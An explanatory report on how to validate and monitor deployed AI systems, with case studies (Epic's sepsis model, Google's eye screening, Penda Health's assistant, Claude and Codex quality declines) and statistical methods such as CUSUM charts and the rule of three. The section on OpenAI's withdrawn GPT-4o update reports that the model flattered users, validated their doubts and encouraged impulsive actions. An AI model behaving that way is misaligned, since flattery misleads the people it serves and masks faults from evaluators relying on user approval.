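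The team first suspected that a change in the patients was the cause, because the new infants were younger and the split between left and right kidneys was different. Adjusting for both raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the program read them raised the AUROC to about 0.85. After retraining, the program reached 0.91 on a second group of new patients, but it still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys.

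Records can differ between hospitals in less visible ways. If staff at one hospital enter a billing code for a suspected infection and staff at another wait until a laboratory confirms it, a model that uses the code gets different information from each. Workflow also determines which data exist when the model runs. A model that needs a blood count will have less information in an emergency department that draws blood late.

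### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

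University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations, and only about 12% of those alerts were correct. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

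The Michigan team changed the test as well as the hospital, so the difference between 0.63 and the company's figures does not measure the effect of the move alone. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis.

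The choice of sepsis definition alone can considerably change a model's measured performance. In a later study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. A hospital comparing its own result with a published one therefore needs to check that both used the same definition.

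A 2023 study applied the first version of the Epic sepsis model to more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

These results are for the first version, which has largely been replaced, although more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. Epic released the second version in 2022 and let each customer train it on local records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model to their own patients. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. The table shows the study's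 results with the alert threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
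| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, and Epic's figures for it were much closer to what outsiders found. But the thresholds could not be copied from one site to another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so its alerts would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

The alerts at Michigan were also right less often than those at MetroHealth, even though sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan. Higher prevalence alone would have made Michigan's alerts right more often. With MetroHealth's specificity, about 39% of them would have been right. Michigan's figures came from a large academic centre that treats complicated cases, and Wong and colleagues think such patients are harder for the model to tell apart. A hospital that adjusted a published figure only for its own sepsis rate would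 have badly misjudged how often its alerts were right.

Wong and colleagues also found a clear effect of workflow. Epic advises against relying on the score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, compared with about 10% at Emory. The researchers left these cases out of the accuracy figures, but a hospital deciding how much to rely on the alert should count them as cases the alert cannot catch.

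Results from several hospitals do tell the next one something, and a standard calculation gives an idea of how much. If results at different hospitals follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction range for a new hospital is

mean ± t·s·√(1 + 1/k),

where k is the number of hospitals tested, s is the standard deviation of their results and t is a multiplier that is larger when k is small. The four AUROCs in the table have a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.046, and t is 3.18. The range for a fifth health system runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. Twenty health systems with the same spread would narrow it to between 0.77 and 0.97, but further tests would hardly narrow it any more, because the remaining width reflects real differences between hospitals. A single external test gives no estimate of the spread at all. For that reason, one good external result is weak evidence that a system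 generalises.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand and India

In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a field study of 11 Thai clinics that were using the company's system to check photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The system had performed as well as specialists on existing photographs. In the clinics, nurses often took the pictures in rooms that were not dark enough, and the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections delayed screening, and one clinic lost its connection for two hours during a session.

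A test that counted only the images the system accepted would have missed this problem, because the system's grades on those images were no less accurate. If a system detects 90% of disease in the images it accepts but rejects 21% of images regardless of disease, it finds only about 71% of cases on the spot. The study's rules required patients with rejected images to see a specialist. This policy was cautious, but some of those patients faced a long journey even though a nurse could see that the eye was healthy.

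Later results were good. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine sites in Thailand's national screening programme. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images. In 2025, Arthur Brant and colleagues published a check of the system in routine use at 45 sites in southern India. For the severe forms, it had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. Because fewer than 4% of the patients had those forms, only about half of those it flagged had them, as the formula for PPV predicts.

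The system's accuracy on good photographs therefore carried over fairly well to new countries, but the rejection rate and queue length depended on the clinic. A health ministry could reasonably take accuracy figures from published studies and run a short local trial to find out how many of its own nurses' photographs the system accepts. Few products have this much external validation. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a 2025 survey of eye-imaging products, lists external validation of Google's tool in four countries, while several other products have been tested in only one country or have no external validation.

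### Penda Health's assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients on their own. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to read the officer's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. *Africa's AI health moment is here*, an opinion article in Devex, questions how well such results apply to the ordinary primary care clinics that most Kenyans use.

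In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

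After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401, while at the Pipeline clinic they saw 90 and 585 respectively. Differences between clinics in the same city, under the same management, were large enough to hide or reverse the apparent effect of the tool. The estimate showed a benefit at 14 of the 16 clinics, but each clinic had only about 12 treatment failures, too few for its result to be reliable on its own.

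Expert reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the records of officers who had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Yet officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases and ignored it in 23%. A test of the model alone would have produced the 92% figure but would not have shown how officers used the advice. Officers at a clinic with different supervision or longer queues might well use the same advice differently.

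A 14-day measure may also miss benefits that are rare or slow to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri credited the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A child sent home with an undetected defect might not count as a treatment failure two weeks later.

Agweyu and colleagues warn against applying their result to rural or public clinics. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, which may have left less room for improvement than at a clinic with weaker oversight. But such a clinic may also lack the tests, medicines or specialists needed to act on an alert, so it is hard to guess whether the benefit there would be larger or smaller. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, and the researchers describe their findings as a benchmark for its time.

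### Silent trials

A hospital can test a system on its own patients before anyone relies on it. In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases in the intended setting, but staff do not see its output. Researchers later compare the output with what happened to the patients. Kwong and colleagues found their file-format problem this way, before it could affect a child's treatment. The Mass General Brigham study was also a silent trial, in which Epic's model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes for more than five months.

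Youssef and colleagues recommend testing a model on the site's historical records first, then running it silently and adjusting it with the data collected. A silent run can expose faults that the test on historical records misses, such as a laboratory result that reaches the database hours after the decision it was meant to inform. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) adds that a silent run lets a hospital estimate how many alerts its staff would receive. In the Mass General Brigham study, a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases would have flagged 21% of all encounters, and about one in nine of those flagged would have been a true case. Before switching the alerts on, a hospital can decide whether its nurses could handle that many.

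Silent trials also avoid a distortion that affects tests of live systems. The usual research definition of sepsis depends partly on whether clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the patient is more likely to meet the definition, and the alert is more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. They would have preferred to run both versions of the model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

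A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to a system. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) notes that such a trial cannot directly establish whether a tool reduces workload or reporting time. In Nairobi, a silent trial could have measured the number of alerts and the quality of the advice, but it would not have shown that officers fully followed the most serious alerts only a fifth of the time. In Thailand, it would have revealed the rejected photographs and slow uploads if nurses had taken and sent the pictures as they would in a real session, but not how many patients would travel to a specialist.

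Hospitals also run these trials in very different ways. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for the trials and wide variation in how researchers report them. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes an international project, CANAIRI, that is developing such guidance.

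### Sites with too few cases

One objection to local validation is that small hospitals lack the patients and staff to do it. Large hospitals often skip it too, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them locally.

Small hospitals have few cases on which to test a model. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 patients who have the condition. The Mass General Brigham study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, and together they had 102 sepsis cases among 11,215 encounters in five and a half months. If the cases were evenly divided, each hospital would need about 15 months to collect 140. Training a model locally would be even harder, as Dutta and colleagues trained their version on about 250,000 encounters from across the whole hospital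 system.

Other checks need far fewer patients. If staff review the first 100 alerts and find that 13 are right, the true share of correct alerts is probably between 8% and 21%, which is precise enough to decide whether the alerts are worth the interruptions. Severe faults show up even sooner. The kidney program originally flagged 31% of unobstructed kidneys. If it had flagged ten unobstructed kidneys in a row, each from a different infant, that would have been enough to show that something was broken, because the chance of this happening with the program working as designed was less than one in 100,000.

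A small hospital can also combine its own result with results from elsewhere. A common method gives the local result a weight of

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

and gives the average from other hospitals the remainder. Here τ is the standard deviation of true results between hospitals, and SE is the standard error of the local result, which grows as the number of cases falls. For the two critical access hospitals together, the AUROC had a standard error of about 0.015. Using the spread of 0.046 from Wong and colleagues' four health systems as τ, the local result gets a weight of about 90%. Under the definition of sepsis that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for public health surveillance, the two hospitals had only 31 cases and a standard error of about 0.03, but the local result would still get about 70%. Four health systems give only a rough value for τ, so these weights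 are approximate. Even so, when hospitals differ this much, a few dozen local cases can be more informative about a hospital than thousands from somewhere else.

The lack of staff may be harder to overcome. The two critical access hospitals belong to a large system whose researchers mapped the data, trained the model and analysed the results. An independent rural hospital has no such team. It could probably review 100 alerts, which takes a clinician's time and access to patient records. Finding the cases the model missed is much more work, because someone has to search the records of patients who never triggered an alert. Several similar hospitals could pool their cases and share an analyst for this search, provided they agree on one definition of the condition and report each hospital's results separately.

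## How long does evidence stay valid after deployment?

A hospital that tests a system on its own patients in March learns how well it worked in March. Nobody can calculate in advance how long that result will hold, because it depends on what changes afterwards. A formula for the average error rate helps to show where change can enter:

E = Σ P(x) · e(x).

P(x) is the share of cases of type x, and e(x) is how often the system gets that type wrong.

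The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change after deployment, which statisticians call data drift or covariate shift. For example, suppose the airline's refund agent always mishandles requests from passengers with two surnames. If new routes to Spain raise the share of these requests from 1% to 4%, the agent's overall error rate rises from 5% to about 8%.

In concept drift, the right answer to the same request changes, which changes e(x). If the airline extends its refund window from 14 days to 30 and the agent still applies the old policy, it will wrongly refuse requests it would have correctly refused the day before.

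Updating the model or the software that runs it also changes e(x), for better or worse. Finally, using the system can change the outcomes by which people judge it. For example, doctors who act on a warning may prevent the illness it predicted.

Some of these changes are much easier to see than others. If the airline receives 5,000 requests a week, the new routes raise the number from two-surname passengers from about seven a day to nearly 30. If the airline counts these passengers, it would see the increase on the first day, before anyone had checked a decision. But most changes in the mix of passengers do no harm. The longer refund window may not change the requests, so someone has to compare the agent's decisions with the new policy to find the problem.

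### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose a model flags 100 hospital patients, 60 of whom will deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 20 who deteriorate. In a silent trial, 60% of its flags are correct, and it flags 75% of the patients who deteriorate (60 of 80).

Staff then begin to see the alarms, and prompt treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among flagged patients. Only 30 of the 100 now deteriorate. In the hospital's records, 30% of the alarms are right and the model has caught 30 of 50 cases, or 60%. The model is as good as it was and the patients are better off, but both figures have fallen. If treatment prevents a share q of the deteriorations,

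apparent PPV = PPV · (1 − q),

so a treatment that always worked would make every alarm look false.

Retraining on these records can harm patients. The new model learns that patients of this kind usually recover, so it gives them lower scores and staff no longer treat them early. Alerts can also make a condition look more common in the records. Sepsis alerts, for example, prompt tests and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis.

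Evaluators have several ways round the problem, apart from a silent trial before launch:

- The hospital can hide a random 10% of alarms from staff and see what happens to those patients. With 100 alarms a month, a year of this gives 120 untreated alarms, enough to measure a PPV of 60% to within about nine points. This is ethical only while doctors are genuinely unsure whether the alarms help.
- It can introduce the system ward by ward in random order and use the waiting wards for comparison. This measures the benefit to patients, but only until the last ward has the system.
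- If alarms start at a score of 60, patients who score 59 and 61 have almost the same underlying risk. A sudden drop in deteriorations just above 60 therefore measures what the alarm achieves. Nobody has to hide a warning, but the hospital needs many patients near the threshold and learns little about the rest.
- Clinicians can review what was known when the alarm went off, without seeing the outcome, and judge whether a warning was justified. Almost any hospital can do this, though it replaces an outcome with an opinion.

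Statistical adjustment is another option, but it works only if the records contain the reasons staff treated some flagged patients and not others. Records rarely contain all of these reasons.

### From signal to repair

The most direct signal to monitor for the refund agent is the share of wrong decisions. Complaints, staff overrides and the cost of each task are available sooner and cover every request, but they can change for unrelated reasons. For example, overrides may fall because the agent has improved or because staff have stopped checking its decisions.

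Next, someone has to obtain the correct answers. The airline might have an employee recheck 50 decisions a week. The employee should pick them at random rather than from complaints, because a passenger who wrongly received a refund is unlikely to complain. In other settings, a delay is unavoidable. A hospital can't score a forecast of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days have passed, which adds to the time the alarm needs.

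The airline then sets an alarm rule, preferably before it sees the data. When the alarm goes off, the airline should check the measurement first, since a stricter new reviewer can produce the same jump in errors as a faulty agent. If the jump is real, engineers can break the errors down by software version, type of request and date, and replay the failed requests on an earlier version. If the earlier version gets them right, an update probably caused the errors. If it fails too, the requests or the policy have probably changed.

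The last step is to repair the system or withdraw it. The airline needs a working older version or a manual process to fall back on, and a named person with the authority to switch. After a repair, the airline should test the system again and establish a new baseline.

### How many cases an alarm needs

Suppose the agent's normal error rate is 5% and the airline wants to know if it reaches 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The number of decisions it must check is about

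n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is 0.05 and p₁ is 0.08. The two multipliers come from the bell curve: z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. The numerator is 0.587, and dividing by 0.03 and squaring gives about 380 cases. In practice, the airline would raise the alarm if it found 27 or more errors among them.

At 50 checks a week, this takes nearly eight weeks. Over that time, an agent handling 5,000 requests a week would make more than 1,100 extra wrong decisions.

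| Rise in error rate | Cases to check | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 3,100 | 62 weeks |
| 5% to 8% | 380 | Nearly 8 weeks |
| 5% to 10% | 150 | 3 weeks |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the airline knows the normal rate exactly and the reviewers make no mistakes. If the airline has to estimate the normal rate from an equally large earlier sample, it needs about 830 cases in each period. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, the measured error rate rises from 4% to 6.4%, which takes about 480 cases to detect.

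The calculation also covers only a single test at the end of eight weeks. An airline that ran a fresh test every week with the same 5% false-alarm rate would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Control charts and sequential tests are designed for checking data repeatedly.

The simplest control chart plots the error rate each week and triggers an alarm when it crosses a limit, traditionally three standard deviations above the normal rate. With 50 cases a week the limit is 14.2%, so eight errors in one week trigger the alarm. False alarms occur about once in six years. However, if the true rate rises to 8%, a week with eight errors is still unusual, and the alarm takes 23 weeks on average to go off.

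A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at detecting small, lasting changes because it carries evidence over from one case to the next. After each case, the airline updates a running score:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − 0.064).

Here x_i is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one. The constant, 0.064, lies between the two error rates, so the score tends to fall to zero when the error rate is 5% and to rise when it is 8%. The airline raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold.

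| Chart | Average time to notice a rise to 8% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly chart | 23 weeks | 6 years |
| CUSUM with a high threshold | About 9 weeks | 6 years |
| CUSUM with a lower threshold | About 5 weeks | 1 year |

The weekly chart is still worth keeping for severe faults. If the error rate jumps to 30%, the chart has a 99% chance of detecting the change in the first week.

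A sequential test suits a question that needs a single answer, such as whether last week's update made the agent worse. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, each error adds ln(0.08/0.05), or 0.47, to a running total, and each correct decision subtracts 0.032. The airline stops the test and concludes that the agent is worse if the total reaches 2.77, or that it is not if the total falls to −1.56. With the same chances of a wrong conclusion as before, the test takes about 240 cases on average if the agent's error rate is 8% and 190 if it is 5%, though it can take more than 380.

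All these methods assume that errors are independent, so faults that affect many requests at once will cause extra false alarms unless the airline widens the limits.

### Degraded Claude responses in 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the decline to three faults in the software and hardware set-up that runs the models.

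From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software sent some short requests to servers configured for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing between servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers began to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that selects each successive word or word fragment. They removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem it addressed, and this exposed a compiler fault that sometimes discarded the most likely one.

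Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The decline must also have been hard to detect because only a small share of requests was affected. Even if every misrouted request had failed, an error rate of 5% would have risen only to about 5.8%, and detecting that increase takes roughly 5,000 checked cases.

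The harm was much more concentrated than the average shows. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted, and the routing software tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server. Some users therefore had consistently poor service while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other. Comparing results between groups of servers would probably have exposed the fault far sooner than averaging all requests.

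Engineers also could not freely read the affected conversations, because Anthropic's privacy controls restrict access to chats that users have not submitted as feedback. The company fixed the routing on 4 September and reversed the other changes between 2 and 12 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September. Afterwards, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations, committed to running them continuously on live systems, added a test for stray characters and began work on tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

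### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

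The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. The user trial was poorly suited to catching flattery because it relied heavily on user approval, as did part of the training, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it.

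By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process, decided that behavioural problems could block a launch even when metrics look good, and promised to announce subtle updates as well as major ones. It also planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback.

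OpenAI acted within days, whereas Anthropic needed a month to fix its routing. The size of the affected group probably explains much of the difference. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the update changed the behaviour of its main model for all of them. The routing fault at first affected fewer than one request in 100.

### Coding agents in 2026

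A similar decline affected Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes in the product around the models:

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| Software meant to clear old reasoning once after an idle hour, which then cleared it at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
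| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, to reduce long waits, and its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. Users disagreed about whether the shorter waits were worth it. A setting like this can considerably change how an agent works. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest level tested increased its average number of actions per task from 24 to 43, with the surrounding software unchanged.

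The memory fault got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from engineers who tried to reproduce it. The instruction about length had also passed several weeks of testing. The company found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set.

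Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version, test every change to the agent's standing instructions on each model, and release risky changes gradually. Faults recurred even though the company had adopted more sensitive evaluations after those in 2025, which suggests that better tests of the model do not protect users from changes elsewhere in the system.

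In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of such changes by running one unchanged model with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source program that gives a model its instructions and tools. Each release attempted the same 50 software repairs. The success rate did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as much computation. With only 50 tasks per release, the study could have missed a small improvement or decline. But every example of lower quality they documented had passed the project's automated checks. They also found that five such programs averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. At that pace, the airline in the worked example could not finish checking 380 decisions made by one version before the next replaced it.

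Investigating user complaints does not always reveal a major fault, however. In October 2025, OpenAI assigned a team of engineers to spend a week investigating, full-time, reports that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they found no single large cause. They did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, and a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also adding more tools to Codex and running more sessions so long that the model had to summarise its earlier work, which made it less accurate. Some of the decline was therefore probably due to drift in the inputs, which OpenAI had encouraged by adding the summary feature.

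### NIST's survey of monitoring

In March 2026, NIST published a survey of monitoring practice, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 participants in the NIST AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team classified excerpts from the papers in the same way. They identified six kinds of monitoring, shown here with examples for the refund agent.

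| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Refund agent (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of wrong decisions |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality results | How often staff override the agent, and why |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Attempts to trick the agent into paying |
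| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Refusals that break consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether some groups stop claiming refunds they are owed |

The survey records what practitioners find difficult but doesn't test any monitoring method. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before Anthropic's first account appeared. The survey still shows that the practice is unsettled. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, baselines and high-quality correct answers to compare outputs with. One said it was unclear what the plan was "when an anomaly is detected", so some organisations may be collecting signals that nobody is ready to act on.

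Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether to check after particular events or on a schedule. Using both seems best, because a deployer that knows about an update can retest at once, but drift in the inputs or in the right answers often happens unannounced, and only regular sampling will find it.

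Questions about methods include which tests can carry over from before release and how to combine automated checks with human ones. A fixed set of test requests, run every day on the live system, catches faulty updates well. It will miss errors that affect passengers with two surnames if the set includes none, and outdated answers about the new refund policy until somebody corrects the answer key. A random sample of real requests covers both, but people have to read private messages to check it.

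### The price of finding out sooner

The airline can shorten the eight-week wait by checking more decisions. Suppose each check costs c, each undetected error costs h, and a deterioration that adds r errors a week happens once every T weeks on average. If the airline checks m decisions a week and needs n in total, its average weekly cost is about

c·m + (n/m)·r·h/T,

which is lowest when m = √(n·r·h/(c·T)). With n = 380, r = 150, a $20 cost per error, a $5 cost per check and one deterioration a year, the best number is about 66 checks a week. At 50 the total cost is only 4% higher, so the original plan was reasonable. If each error cost $2,000, as it might in a clinic, the best number would be about 660. The square root means that errors a hundred times as costly justify only ten times as many checks.

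The calculation leaves out false alarms. How much work they create depends mainly on the response. Replaying some failed requests may take an engineer an hour, whereas withdrawing the system leaves staff to handle 5,000 requests by hand. A sensible deployer would therefore set a low threshold for a quick check and a higher one for withdrawal, unless a single error could do serious harm. Engineers will still learn to ignore the alarm if it prompts too many quick checks.

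Privacy is harder to include in the formula. The restrictions that slowed Anthropic's engineers protect everyone who tells a chatbot something personal, and most of those conversations have nothing to do with any fault. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's actions in an incident report can identify a user even without a name. A deployer can reduce the intrusion by running test requests on every group of servers, counting errors automatically and opening conversations only when users submit them. But submitted conversations are a biased sample because, as one workshop participant pointed out, the people who respond to feedback requests tend to be unhappy. Their reports would have helped engineers find the misrouted messages, but might have missed the flattery in GPT-4o because many people who tried that version liked it.

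## How much use must be observed to judge rare failures?

The airline needed about 380 checked decisions to notice errors rising from 5% to 8%. Much rarer failures may never appear in a sample of that size, but a clean record still sets a limit on how high the failure rate could be. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

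(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

When a system has had no failures, statisticians can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of trials, a method called the rule of three. A system with no failures in 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, although the true rate may be far lower. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

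### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to travel without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

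Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time. Even with no deaths, that would have been too few miles to rule out a death rate 200 times that of human drivers.

A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

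Showing a modest improvement takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show that self-driving cars have a death rate 20% lower than human drivers'. It criticises such estimates for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters less for RAND's figure than for others, because cars with that death rate would have more than 40 deaths in 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety before release.

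### Acne prescriptions in Utah

The same arithmetic applies to a much smaller trial. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. The system treats adults whose acne is not severe, and it can choose only from a set of approved topical treatments.

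If physicians checked every decision and found none wrong, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The physicians recognise every error. If they miss a fifth of them, the limits rise to about 3.75% and 0.75%. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also be more inclined to agree with it.
- The system stays the same. If Nolla changed the model after the 300th patient, only 200 patients would count towards the new version, and its limit would be 1.5%.
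- Later patients resemble the early ones, and each patient adds an independent decision. A refill for someone already in the count adds little.
- Everyone agrees on what a wrong prescription is.

A record with no disagreements is unlikely. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of 100 consecutive agreements would be under 2%. Four disagreements in the first 100 patients would put the upper limit at about 9%, and 20 in 500 would put it just under 6%. But many of the disagreements may not be errors, because two competent doctors can prefer different creams.

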